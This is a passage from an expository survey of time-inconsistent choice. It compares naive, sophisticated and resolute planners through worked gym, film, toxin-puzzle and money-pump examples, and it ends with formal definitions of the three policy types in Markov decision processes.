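Whether naive or sophisticated agents are better off depends on whose preferences count. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly use those of an imaginary self before the first period, which gives all later periods equal weight. By this standard, a sophisticated agent does at least as well as a naive one when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, a sophisticated agent can lose a great deal from a small bias. For example, an agent with β = 0.9 might be offered a reward that starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step for 50 steps, reaching about 117. Each self would take the present reward over the next one because 0.9 × 1.1 is less than 1. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes 1 at the start, while the naive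 agent waits until the second-to-last step and takes about 107.

Sophistication can still do better than naivety when rewards are immediate, because some immediate rewards lead to larger costs later. Suppose β = 1/2 and an agent can have 1 now, 10 at the next step followed by a later cost of 16, or 3 at the step after that. The naive agent plans to wait for the 3, but at the second step it values the 10 at 10 − 16/2 = 2 and the 3 at only 3/2, so it takes the 10 and loses 6 overall. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 1.

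### Paying for precommitment

In the version with the coupon, the sophisticated agent's first self values the best film at 13/2 = 6.5 but gets only 3, so it would give up to 3.5 for a coupon valid only on the fourth Saturday. A naive agent would give up nothing for the same coupon, because it already expects to wait for that Saturday. It would still benefit from the restriction, because without it the agent will end up with a film that its first self values at only 4.

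In the gym example, a contract that fines the agent for skipping exercise would be enough to make it exercise. Once the agent has the membership, it prefers going home to exercising by a margin of 1, so any immediate fine above 1 changes its choice. The agent never pays the fine, and its first self gets the plan it values at 1 instead of an outcome it values at 0. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to 1 for such a contract.

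But sophisticated agents don't always want to bind themselves. In the version with the report, the first self assigns costs of 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5 to writing it on each of the four Saturdays. It prefers the second Saturday and correctly expects to write the report then, so it would gain nothing from precommitment. A week earlier, the same person would have assigned costs of 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and would have accepted an extra cost of up to 1 to commit herself to the first Saturday.

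Strotz thought that people precommit often. His examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Precommitment serves the self that arranges it, even if that self is impatient. Strotz therefore also counted buying on credit as precommitment, since it gives the present self a pleasure and forces later selves to pay. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more. He explained that they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep options open as well as to close them.

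This makes it hard to measure the demand for precommitment from what people buy. Laibson took large holdings of houses, pensions and other hard-to-sell assets as evidence that people want to restrict themselves. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy houses, and that tax-favoured pensions may be better understood as incentives governments and employers design to influence other people's behaviour. A naive person would respond to those incentives too.

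### Costs and rewards on graphs

Foresight limits the extra effort that present bias can cause. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent in the graph model, which weights the effort of its next step b = 1/β times as heavily as that of later steps, never expends more than b times the minimum total effort, however large the graph is.

The proof works backwards from the target. Let C(u) be what the agent will really pay from stage u, and O(u) the lowest possible cost from there. Suppose the cheapest route from u begins with a step of cost c\* to stage v\*, but the agent prefers a step of cost c to stage v. It must then be true that

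b·c + C(v) ≤ b·c\* + C(v\*).

The agent's actual cost, c + C(v), is at most the left side. If the bound already holds at v\*, so that C(v\*) ≤ b·O(v\*), the right side is at most b·(c\* + O(v\*)), which equals b·O(u). The bound therefore holds at u as well and, by induction, at every earlier stage. This argument fails for a naive agent because it chooses its step using O(v) but then incurs a different cost.

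When the effort needed to write the report grew by half each day and b = 2, a naive writer who could postpone it 20 times ended up using about 3,325 units of effort instead of 1. A sophisticated writer with the same deadline writes it on the first day. If the deadline were a day later, she would write it on the second day, using 1.5 units of effort.

A sophisticated agent can still do worse than a naive one on a particular graph, by a factor close to b. Suppose b = 2, so immediate effort counts double, and a job takes 10 units of effort today plus a follow-up of 1 unit tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. A contractor would do the whole job for a payment tomorrow worth 21.8 units. The naive agent expects to do the follow-up tomorrow, so it counts the job as 20 + 1 = 21 and starts work. It then postpones the follow-up, for a total of 11.9 units. The sophisticated agent foresees the postponement,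 counts the job as 20 + 1.9 = 21.9, and hires the contractor for 21.8. Its total is 9.9 units higher than the naive agent's, although postponing would have added only 0.9.

A sophisticated agent never starts a task that it will abandon, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a larger reward for finishing the task can stop the agent from starting. Suppose b = 2 and the task has two steps. The first step costs 3, and the second costs 3 if the agent does it promptly and 5 if it waits.

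- With a prize of 9, the agent would never do the second step late, because that would feel like 10. It therefore does the step promptly, and from the start the task looks like 6 + 3 = 9, which is just worthwhile.
- With a prize of 10, it would do the second step even if it were late. The middle self then prefers to wait, since 5 is less than 6. From the start the task looks like 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent doesn't begin.
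- With a prize of 11, it begins again, and pays 8 in total instead of 6.

The unwinding in the film example generalizes to problems where every step brings a reward and the agent wants to maximize the total. A sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share of the best total, whereas a naive one always gets at least 1/b of it. Precommitment can prevent much of this loss. In the example where the reward grows by 10% a step, removing the option to stop at the second-to-last step is enough. The self one step earlier then prefers to wait for the end, since 0.9 × 117 is more than 97, and so do all the earlier selves. Raising the final reward from 117.4 to about 118.6 also works.

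Kleinberg and colleagues study how well such devices work across all graphs. Giving up reward at the start to increase later rewards can still leave an exponential loss. Adding shortcuts that carry no reward always secures at least 1/(bn) of the original best total, where n is the number of nodes. Removing a fraction 2/k of the edges, for any k above 2, can secure at least 1/n^k of that total. This guarantee is weak unless the graph is large. For example, removing a tenth of the edges guarantees only 1/n^20 of that total.

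### Who saves more

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show that the answer depends on the utility function and not on the discount weights. They assume that consuming c gives utility c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption, and θ = 1 is logarithmic utility. The sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1, the same share if θ equals 1, and a smaller share if θ is below 1. This holds for any positive discount weights that produce inconsistency, whether biased towards the present or the future, except in the last two periods, when the two types cannot differ.

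For the consumer with 120 units, three periods, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the amounts left after the first period are as follows.

| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40 | 37.2 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 70.7 |

The sophisticated consumer knows that her second self will take too much of whatever she leaves. This gives her a reason to save less, because each unit saved is less useful to her, and a reason to save more, because her savings will provide for the later periods less well than they could. The two effects cancel when θ = 1, and the second is stronger when θ is higher.

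In the model of Groneck and colleagues, sophisticated people save more than naive people only when θ is above 1. This result still holds when investment returns are risky, but fails when wages are risky or people cannot borrow freely. It depends on each self consuming the same share of its wealth however much it has. Otherwise an earlier self can change the share a later self consumes by leaving it more or less wealth. Groneck and colleagues suggest that if sophisticated people always saved more, campaigns to make people aware of their inconsistency could usefully supplement financial incentives.

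### Objections

The film example shows how badly a sophisticated agent can do by its own preferences. It sees the worst film on the first Saturday, yet all four of its selves would prefer it to see the best one on the fourth. The first self values seeing the best film then at 6.5 and seeing the worst film now at 3, and the other selves would have a film to look forward to instead of nothing. Lattimore and Hutter themselves say that it isn't always clear that players should follow a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

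A defender can answer that no self was in a position to choose the fourth Saturday. The first self could only wait, and waiting would have led to the film worth 5. An equilibrium guarantees that no self can do better by changing its own action alone, but they could still all do better by changing their actions together. On this view, the problem is that the agent cannot precommit. Advocates of resolute choice reply that an agent can carry out a plan simply because it has adopted it. The gym is a harder case for them, because the self that has to exercise would be worse off by its own weights.

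Another objection is that the agent has to know its future preferences exactly. In the version with the report, suppose the writer's β is 1/2 but she believes it will be 0.65 from next week. On the second Saturday she predicts that she will write the report on the third, since 8 is less than 0.65 × 13 = 8.45. So she waits and ends up missing the best film, as the naive writer does. An error in the other direction does less harm here. If she believed β would be 0.3, she would expect to delay until the last Saturday, so she would write the report at once.

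Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is general when agents minimise costs. An agent that overestimates its bias, believing that it counts the present b′ times as heavily when the true factor is b, incurs at most b′ times the lowest possible cost. No such bound holds for an agent that underestimates its bias. A cautious planner who is unsure of her future preferences should therefore assume the worst about them when she faces costs. This is poor advice when she is waiting for a reward, because pessimism about later selves makes a sophisticated agent act too soon.

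An agent that knows its preferences exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do. If the enjoyment at the gym were worth 32 instead of 30, the self with the membership would be indifferent between exercising and going home, at −16 + 32/2 = 0. For the first self, buying is worth about 1.67 if the later self exercises and −1 if it doesn't, so its decision depends on how the later self will break the tie. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that people act when they are indifferent, and they point out that exact ties occur only at particular values. Strotz's description of consistent planning suggests that the first self may choose the plan it prefers, since the later self is willing to carry out either one. Under this rule, the first self buys the membership.

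Even without ties, a sophisticated agent's forecast of its own choices may not be unique if the problem has no last step from which to work backwards. Lattimore and Hutter return to the agent that counts only the present step and the next one, and that never stops to cash in when it is naive. It has two subgame-perfect policies: stop at every odd step, or stop at every even step. Each is consistent because a self waits for the larger payment if it expects its successor to stop, and otherwise stops. Both policies avoid endless delay, but the agent gets 1/2 under the first and 2/3 under the second. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the policies because it moves first, and that it should wait for the 2/3. This works only if its successor takes the wait as a sign that it is expected to stop.

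## Resolute choice and the dispute over its rationality

A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, adopts the one it ranks highest and carries it out, even at a step where it would rather do something else. For example, it buys a gym membership and then exercises as planned. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave resolute choice its best-known defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

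McClennen's agent foresees temptation, as a sophisticated agent does. It knows that if it were at the gym with a membership but no plan, it would go home. But it expects its plan to affect what it does, so it treats buying the membership and then exercising as an available option.

### Precommitment, habit and change of preference

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines resolute choice as acting on one's adopted plans even where one would have acted differently without them. One could therefore test for resolute choice by removing the plan, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

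Precommitment and habit differ from resolute choice because neither requires the agent to be guided by a plan when it acts. An agent that has signed a contract fining it for skipping exercise will exercise even if it has forgotten its plan, because the fine has made going home worse. A resolute agent exercises because it planned to, even though it could go home without being fined. Someone who exercises every Tuesday out of habit would do so without a plan, and might continue long after it had stopped being a good idea.

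A real change of preference fails too. Suppose the agent comes to enjoy being fit more, so that fitness is worth 40 instead of 30. Exercising is then worth −16 + 40/2 = 4 to the self with the membership, so the agent needs no resolve to exercise, and a sophisticated agent that foresaw the change would also join.

McClennen blurred this last distinction. He thought that adopting a plan affects how the agent later evaluates its options, and Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) likewise describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the chosen plan. On this reading, the self with the membership no longer prefers to go home, but only because it has a plan to exercise, so its behaviour passes the test. On the other reading, it still prefers to go home and acts against that preference. The behaviour is the same on both readings, but they face different objections.

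### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond introduced a standard example in 1976. Someone curious about an addictive drug can try it and then stop (a), try it and become addicted (b), or abstain (c). At first she prefers a to c and c to b, but once she has tried the drug, she will prefer b to a. Here the drug changes the agent's preferences, while in the gym example the passage of time does. In both cases, the agent foresees the change and learns nothing unexpected.

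A naive person tries the drug, planning to stop, and ends up with b, the worst outcome by her original ranking. A sophisticated person realises that if she tries the drug she will become addicted, so she abstains and gets c. A resolute person tries the drug and stops, which gives her a.

Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, uses a decision tree of the same shape to explain three conditions that McClennen proposed for rational planning:

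- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it remains acceptable at each later step.
- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: the agent aims for the same outcome whether it settles everything in a single choice or decides step by step.
- Separability: the rest of a plan is acceptable at a given step exactly when it would be acceptable to an agent that faced the remaining choices for the first time.

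If the potential addict could settle everything in one choice, she would choose a. Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice each violate a different condition.

| Way of choosing | Outcome | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | b | Dynamic consistency, because she drops the plan she adopted |
| Sophisticated | c | Coincidence, because she would choose a if she could settle everything at once |
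| Resolute | a | Separability, because someone facing only a and b after trying the drug would choose b |

McClennen proved that an agent satisfies all three conditions only if its preferences are stable and meet the other standard requirements. An agent whose preferences reverse must therefore give up at least one condition. According to Verbeek, most writers agree that naive planning is a bad idea, so the dispute is mainly about whether to give up coincidence or separability.

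### McClennen's argument

McClennen's case for giving up separability is practical, and it has three premises:

1. Resolute agents do better than naive and sophisticated ones.
2. An agent can do what it has planned to do.
3. A rational agent adopts the way of choosing that does better.

A rational agent is therefore resolute. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, similarly objects that under the standard theory of rational choice, people who adopt rules together must settle for a second-best outcome. The sophisticated addict also settles for second best when she gives up a for c, although nobody else is stopping her from having a.

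Resolute agents trivially do best by the first self's ranking, because they carry out the plan that the first self ranks highest. But a defender of sophisticated choice can ask why that ranking should settle the matter. McClennen wanted a stronger justification. Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that he wanted plans the agent could defend both when making them and when carrying them out. Verbeek reports that McClennen called resolute choice superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree about what is best.

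Whether the addict meets this standard depends on how she ranks abstaining (c) after trying the drug, even though she can no longer choose it. If her later ranking is b, a, c, she is glad to have tried the drug, and by stopping she does better than the sophisticated person by both her earlier and later rankings. If her later ranking is b, c, a, stopping is so unpleasant that she wishes she had never started, and resolute choice benefits her earlier self at the expense of her later one.

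The gym is a case of the second kind. The self with the membership values exercising at −1 and never having joined at 0, so it would have been better off if the agent had been sophisticated. This holds for any values of the effort and the enjoyment that would tempt it to go home. Once the agent has paid the fee, going home is worth 0, the same as never having joined, so a self that prefers going home to exercising also prefers never having joined to exercising.

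A small change makes both selves gain. Suppose members get a sauna at the second step, worth 1.5, whether or not they exercise.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Buy, then go home | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Go home at once | 0 | 0, but no longer available |

A sophisticated agent still doesn't join, because if it joined it would use the sauna and go home, which its first self values at −0.25. A resolute agent joins and exercises, and both selves that make a decision do better than if it hadn't joined. The film coupon is another case where every self would gain.

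If both selves must gain, then McClennen's premise is true of only some problems. Piper thinks his idea doesn't need this restriction. On her view, resolute choice can be justified even when it doesn't maximise utility, and a person who made no resolution can still ask what she would have resolved if she had thought about it. Someone who wins a gym membership in a raffle might then have a reason to exercise without ever having planned to. McClennen resisted separating resolute choice from its practical benefits, with good reason. Without them, he would need another explanation of why an earlier resolution, let alone a hypothetical one, should count now.

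### Separability

Even when both selves gain from resolute choice, the later self could gain more by abandoning the plan. At the gym with the sauna, the self with the membership gets 0.5 by exercising and 1.5 by going home. Exercising is better than the 0 it would have had without joining, but it has already joined. Gustafsson points out that the alternative to following the plan is now something the agent prefers, rather than what the agent would have faced without the plan.

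This objection relies on separability. In Gustafsson's version, whether an option is rational at a given point in a decision tree cannot depend on parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach. Hammond built a theory of rational choice on a similar idea, which he called consequentialism. On his view, an agent should judge its acts by their consequences, and should therefore behave in the rest of a tree as it would if the tree began there. Most people accept this reasoning about sunk costs, and agree that having paid for a gym membership is not in itself a reason to use it.

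The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that consequentialism goes wrong for people who care about risks they have already borne. He gave the example of a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and a single treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that their mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss it again. She replies that he has had his chance. If she ignored past tosses, she would go on tossing forever.

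Verbeek gives an example based on regret. Someone can take lottery Y now, or wait and then choose between X and Z. Each lottery's prize depends on which of three events occurs, and she doesn't know how likely each event is. She therefore compares each prize with the best one she could have had in the same event, and chooses the lottery whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret among X, Y and Z | Largest regret between X and Z |
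|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | not on offer |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

She initially plans to get X. After passing up Y, she switches to Z if she compares only the remaining options. But she may well regret passing up Y if the first event occurs and Y would have paid $10. If she still includes Y in the comparison, X remains her best choice and she follows her plan.

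In both examples, the past still matters to the person choosing. The mother cares that Benjamin had a fair chance, and the other woman cares about what she passed up. An agent that simply discounts future rewards has no such concern. At the gym, it adds up the discounted rewards ahead of it, and neither the fee nor the earlier plan enters the sum. Machina's reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that everyone must satisfy separability, but it doesn't give the gym's customer a reason to exercise.

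Rabinowicz accepts that resolute agents avoid losses that others suffer, but he denies that rationality requires them to be resolute. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he argues that the rationality of an action is local, meaning that it depends on what the agent believes and values when it acts. He compares an agent's selves to a family whose members share their property but make separate decisions about spending it. A trader can profit from their disagreements even if each of them acts sensibly. The family would be better off if its members coordinated, but failing to do so doesn't make any of them irrational.

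### Why the later self would comply

A sophisticated planner rejects the plan to buy and exercise as infeasible, because she would have a reason to abandon it halfway. Verbeek points out that this judgment also relies on separability. The plan is infeasible for a rational agent only if she must look at each choice as if for the first time, and McClennen denies that she must. The sophisticated planner therefore needs another argument that a rational agent couldn't carry out the plan.

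But a particular agent may still fail to carry out the plan. A program that executes a stored policy has no such difficulty. For people, Rabinowicz treats carrying out a plan as a matter of self-control, which varies from person to person, can improve with training, and tends to work better over short periods than long ones. Someone who can resist a second drink may not be able to keep to a ten-year savings plan. McClennen's premise that an agent can do what it has planned is too strong as a claim about everyone.

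Critics also suspect that resoluteness is a form of precommitment. If the agent could choose a whole plan at the start and its later actions would follow automatically, that choice would be an extra option that the decision tree ought to include. Rabinowicz replies that a resolute agent still has to decide whether to exercise when it gets to the gym, and could decide not to, so the tree needs no extra option.

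Ainslie has proposed that a person may control themselves by treating today's choice as a precedent for similar choices later, which doesn't require looking back. Suppose the gym's customer has another session two steps from now, with the same payoffs. Today's session is worth −1, and the later one −16/3 + 30/4, or about 2.17. If the agent expects to do next time whatever it does today, exercising is worth about 1.17 and skipping both sessions is worth 0, so it exercises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025) describes a related proposal by Robert Nozick, in which a person lets one extra helping of food stand for overeating in general.

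These devices may explain much of what looks like resolute behaviour, but they depend on a belief about the future. Ainslie's agent exercises only if it thinks that skipping today makes skipping next time more likely. That belief gives it no reason to exercise at its last session, or in the original example, where there is only one session.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case where forming a plan benefits you but carrying it out does not. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will receive the money in the morning, hours before you would drink, and keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka rules out arranging a penalty for not drinking or hiring a hypnotist,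 so you can't precommit.

Suppose you will receive a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Most people would happily be ill for a day for that much money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know that you will therefore not drink it, you can hardly intend to. A sophisticated agent foresees this and gets nothing, while a resolute agent forms the intention, receives the money and drinks the toxin.

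Unlike the gym customer's preferences, yours don't reverse here. Both tonight and tomorrow, you would most like to have the money without drinking the toxin, then to have the money and be ill, and last to get nothing. Resolute choice gets you the money and the illness, which you prefer at both times to the nothing you get from sophisticated choice. McClennen's restriction to plans that both selves can defend therefore doesn't exclude drinking the toxin.

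McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier accept this result and say that a person who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement about this, and some philosophers count the result against their theory. The alternative is also uncomfortable, because it implies that a fully rational person who knows all the facts can't earn a million dollars by a means she would gladly accept.

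### Whether success makes a way of choosing rational

The toxin puzzle is hard for McClennen partly because the billionaire pays for an intention that only resolute people can form. Verbeek observes that resolute people benefit here from being resolute, and not only from the better plans that resoluteness recommends. That benefit is a doubtful reason for calling it rational to drink the toxin.

An example from Derek Parfit makes the doubt more serious. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he tells the robber to go ahead and shoot them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber may as well leave. It was rational to take the drug, but the usefulness of being in that state does not make what he says in it rational. A good way of choosing therefore does not make every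 act that follows from it rational.

Gauthier and McClennen could reply that the man is not deliberating, whereas the resolute drinker follows a deliberative procedure that she endorses. David Velleman argues that good results are not enough to make a procedure rational. If we choose a procedure by its results, we are already using a procedure for making choices, whose rationality is what we were trying to establish. He thinks we should use theoretical reasoning to find out which procedure is correct, as we do to find out which methods of forming beliefs are sound. A rational procedure can have bad results, just as a sound method can produce a false belief.

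Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. A person living under Stalin might see that her life would go better if she believed whatever the party claimed, despite the evidence against it. Gauthier argues that nobody could be in a similar position about an action, because if you could tell at the time that an action would make your life go better, a procedure directed at success would already recommend it. Verbeek replies that Gauthier has compared the wrong things, because the aim of belief is truth, not a better life. If you could tell that a claim was true, a procedure directed at truth would also recommend believing it.

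Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of planning rational, and that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be rational in some circumstances. He still holds that a person should not follow a plan she realises will fail. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, sees a conflict between using decision theory to assess choices and using it to guide them. Someone who assesses the resolute agent's whole course of action at the gym from the standpoint of its start will approve of it. But the agent holding the membership card needs guidance about what to do next, and by its present preferences it should go home.

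### Positions in between

Several philosophers have tried to keep some of the benefits of resoluteness without requiring an agent to carry out every plan it adopts. Gauthier proposes that an agent keep to a plan as long as carrying it out is still better for the agent than never having adopted it. The plan to exercise fails this test at the original gym, where carrying it out yields −1 and never adopting it yields 0. An agent that foresees this should not adopt the plan, so it goes home at once. With the sauna, the plan passes because carrying it out yields 0.5. The plan to drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle also passes.

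Michael Bratman thinks a person should normally keep to her plan if, when it is over, she would regret having abandoned it. In the gym example, the effort is in the past by the third step and being fit is worth 30, so the agent would regret having gone home. But someone who drank the toxin would wish she hadn't, because she would have had the money anyway.

| | Gym | Gym with sauna | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
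| Sophisticated choice | Goes home at once | Goes home at once | Can't form the intention |
| Gauthier's test | Goes home at once | Buys and exercises | Intends to drink, and drinks |
| Bratman's condition | Buys and exercises | Buys and exercises | Can't form the intention |

Bratman's condition fits common opinion about temptation and the toxin puzzle better than Gauthier's test does. But in the gym example it gives the last self a lot of authority. That self no longer has to exercise, so it would be glad of any past effort that benefited it, even one with a disutility of 1,000 and a benefit of 1. The condition is plausible only because it applies to plans that the agent has already adopted as best, so the first and last selves agree and together overrule the one that has to exercise.

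Bratman also thinks that a plan deserves some weight when the agent has no preference against it. In the version of the gym example where being fit is worth 32, the self with the membership is indifferent, so the plan can break the tie in favour of exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's more recent work moves away from the idea that a rational person sometimes acts against her current preferences. He now suggests that rationality may put pressure on her to change them.

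Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), focuses on whether a person reconsiders her resolution. She makes it because she expects to be tempted, and its purpose is to stop her from reconsidering when she is. If she had resolved to exercise but reconsidered at the gym, she would go home. Holton thinks she can be rational in not reconsidering, because people who are disposed to keep their resolutions do better than people who reconsider whenever they feel tempted.

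A person should still reconsider her plan in some circumstances, such as when she has hurt her knee. A natural rule for someone with time-inconsistent preferences is to reconsider after learning something new, and not merely because the time to act has come. This rule is hard to follow in practice, because a tempted person can easily find what look like new reasons, such as a slight stiffness in her knee.

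Rabinowicz proposes a compromise he calls wise choice. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020), he rejects separability, as McClennen does, but he also rejects the coincidence condition, so it can matter that the agent has to act in several steps. A wise agent chooses the best of the plans that it predicts it would carry out if it adopted them. It reasons backwards from the end like a sophisticated agent, but its predictions take account of the plan it is considering.

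At the gym, a wise agent with enough self-control buys the membership and exercises, and one without it goes straight home. If the agent thinks it would keep to the plan with probability p, joining is worth p·1 + (1−p)·(−1) = 2p − 1 to its first self, so it should join if p is more than 1/2. This seems merely to describe what a sensible person does, and it does not require her to be resolute. Rabinowicz concludes that wise choice can be reduced to sophisticated choice in a redescribed decision problem, but that the reduction has drawbacks and limits.

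Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are as important as all this suggests. Someone with a memo to write can always surf the web for one more second without missing her deadline. On their view, she has to stop early enough to finish, but it doesn't matter whether she stops when she planned to. This seems right for projects made up of many small steps, none of which is essential. It is less helpful for a single gym session, because skipping it loses the whole benefit.

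### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue against circular preferences, but preferences that reverse over time can also expose an agent to them. Suppose the earlier agent, which discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day, is due to receive $100 in 30 days. A trader offers to replace this with $110 in 31 days for a fee of 50 cents. The exchange is worth about 99 cents to the agent, so a naive agent accepts. On day 30, the trader offers $95 immediately in return for the $110 due the next day. The agent now values that $110 at only about $91.67, so it accepts again and ends up $5.50 worse off than if it had not traded.

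A sophisticated agent foresees the second trade and declines the first, so it keeps its $100. A resolute agent accepts the first trade and refuses the second, so it gets $110 for 50 cents. Some naive consumers are safe as well. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* explains that nobody can impoverish a consumer by trading with her in a market if her choices match those of someone with fixed preferences.

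Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a money pump that can exploit some agents even when they plan ahead by reasoning backwards. They designed it to avoid a weakness in an earlier version, which assumed that an agent would still trust her future rationality at points she could reach only by acting irrationally.

Gustafsson's book includes a pump of this kind. Suppose Alex owns computer A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by more than a dollar. A trader will first offer to leave Alex alone for a dollar. If Alex refuses, the trader will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Alex works backwards. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So his first choice is between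 paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B, and he pays the dollar. A resolute Alex would refuse all three offers and keep A without paying.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how adopting a plan might help, then argues that resolute choice is not a good defence of cyclic preferences, despite seeming to be one.

| Version of resolute choice | What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's main objection |
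|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent follows it against its own preference | It is irrational to act against one's overall preference |
| Revision | The agent changes its preferences to fit | If it needs new preferences to avoid exploitation, the old ones were irrational |
| Constraint | The agent becomes unable to deviate | People can deviate from their plans, and losing that ability would be a further option |
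| Second-order | The agent has a higher-level preference for keeping to it | This preference belongs among its ordinary ones |
| Fine-grained | The agent counts keeping to it as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to care about this for its own sake |
| Conservative | The agent follows it unless it prefers not to | Deviating is not irrational if the agent doesn't prefer the plan |

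The counter-preferential and revision versions correspond to the two readings of McClennen. Gustafsson also argues against the revision version that a trader could make it costly for the agent to change its preferences. If the cost were high enough, changing them would be irrational, and the agent would face the original money pump again.

His main objection to revision is weaker when preferences reverse over time. Alex's preferences form a cycle at a single moment, so if he has to change them to keep his money, something is wrong with them. The gym's customer has one coherent ranking at the start and another later. Changing either to match the other would remove the conflict, and the danger of exploitation alone is not enough to settle which should change.

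The fine-grained version makes resoluteness hard to distinguish from having different preferences. If guilt about breaking its resolution would lower the customer's utility by more than 1, it will exercise once it has resolved to. A sophisticated agent that would feel the same guilt would foresee that it would exercise, so it would join too. Guilt then has the same effect as the fine in the gym contract, but requires no contract.

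*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog reply to Gustafsson, objects that his case against resoluteness assumes separability, which defenders of resolute choice reject. The objection is fair for the fine-grained version, where Gustafsson says that an agent's reasons for adopting a plan no longer matter once the alternatives are gone. It is less clearly fair for the counter-preferential version, where he relies on the claim that a person's preferences over outcomes should already include everything she cares about, so that if she prefers to deviate, nothing counts in favour of the plan. A defender of McClennen has to deny that claim or say that the plan has changed what the person prefers.

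## The three definitions in a Markov decision process

Skalse and Abate define resolute, naive and sophisticated policies by the actions each prescribes, whatever the agent's reasons for taking them. This avoids the question of why a later self would keep to a plan that it no longer prefers, on which philosophers disagree.

### The definitions

As before, let h be the history up to time t. The definitions count delay from two different points, so they need a value function that can start discounting at any step n:

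V_n(π, h) = E[d(n)·r₀ + d(n+1)·r₁ + d(n+2)·r₂ + ...]

E is the expected value when the agent follows policy π after h, r₀ is the reward for its present action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. V_0 discounts rewards by their delay from the present, so it gives the present self's valuation, while V_t discounts them by their delay from the start of the run, so it gives the first self's. Q_n(π, h, a) is the corresponding value of taking action a now and following π afterwards.

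- A policy π is resolute if, after every history h, V_t(π, h) ≥ V_t(ρ, h) for every policy ρ.
- A policy π is naive if, after every history h, each action that π might take is one that some policy ρ with the highest possible V_0(ρ, h) might also take.
- A policy π is sophisticated if, after every history h, each action a that π might take maximises Q_0(π, h, a).

A resolute policy always maximises reward as discounted from the start of the run. At each step, a naive policy takes the first action of a plan that is best when discounting restarts at that step, though the agent need not carry out the rest of the plan. A sophisticated policy also restarts discounting at each step, but takes the action that is best given that the same policy will choose all later actions. In the gym example, these definitions give the three courses of action described earlier.

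One can check whether a policy is resolute or naive by computing the best value any policy could achieve and comparing the policy's actions with it. The test for sophistication instead uses the policy π for both the action being tested and the forecast of later behaviour, so changing what π does later can change what it must do now to be sophisticated.

All three conditions apply after every history, even one the policy would never produce. For sophisticated policies, this requirement is subgame perfection, because each self together with a past trajectory defines a new subgame (*Here, there and everywhere*, 2026).

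### Agreement under exponential discounting

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, a policy that meets any one of the three definitions meets the other two and is optimal in the ordinary sense. For resolute policies, this follows directly because V_t(π, h) equals γ^t·V_0(π, h), and multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

A naive agent may begin one optimal plan and then switch to another. Under exponential discounting, it loses nothing by switching, because the rest of the first plan is still optimal at the next step and any plan the agent switches to is equally good. Formally, an action begins an optimal plan exactly when it maximises the Q-function of an optimal policy, and a policy that takes only such actions is itself optimal.

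The sophisticated case takes more work because its definition only rules out gains from changing a single action. Skalse and Abate point out that a sophisticated policy is a fixed point of policy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly changes a policy's actions to ones that maximise its current Q-function. Under exponential discounting, policy iteration stops only at an optimal policy.

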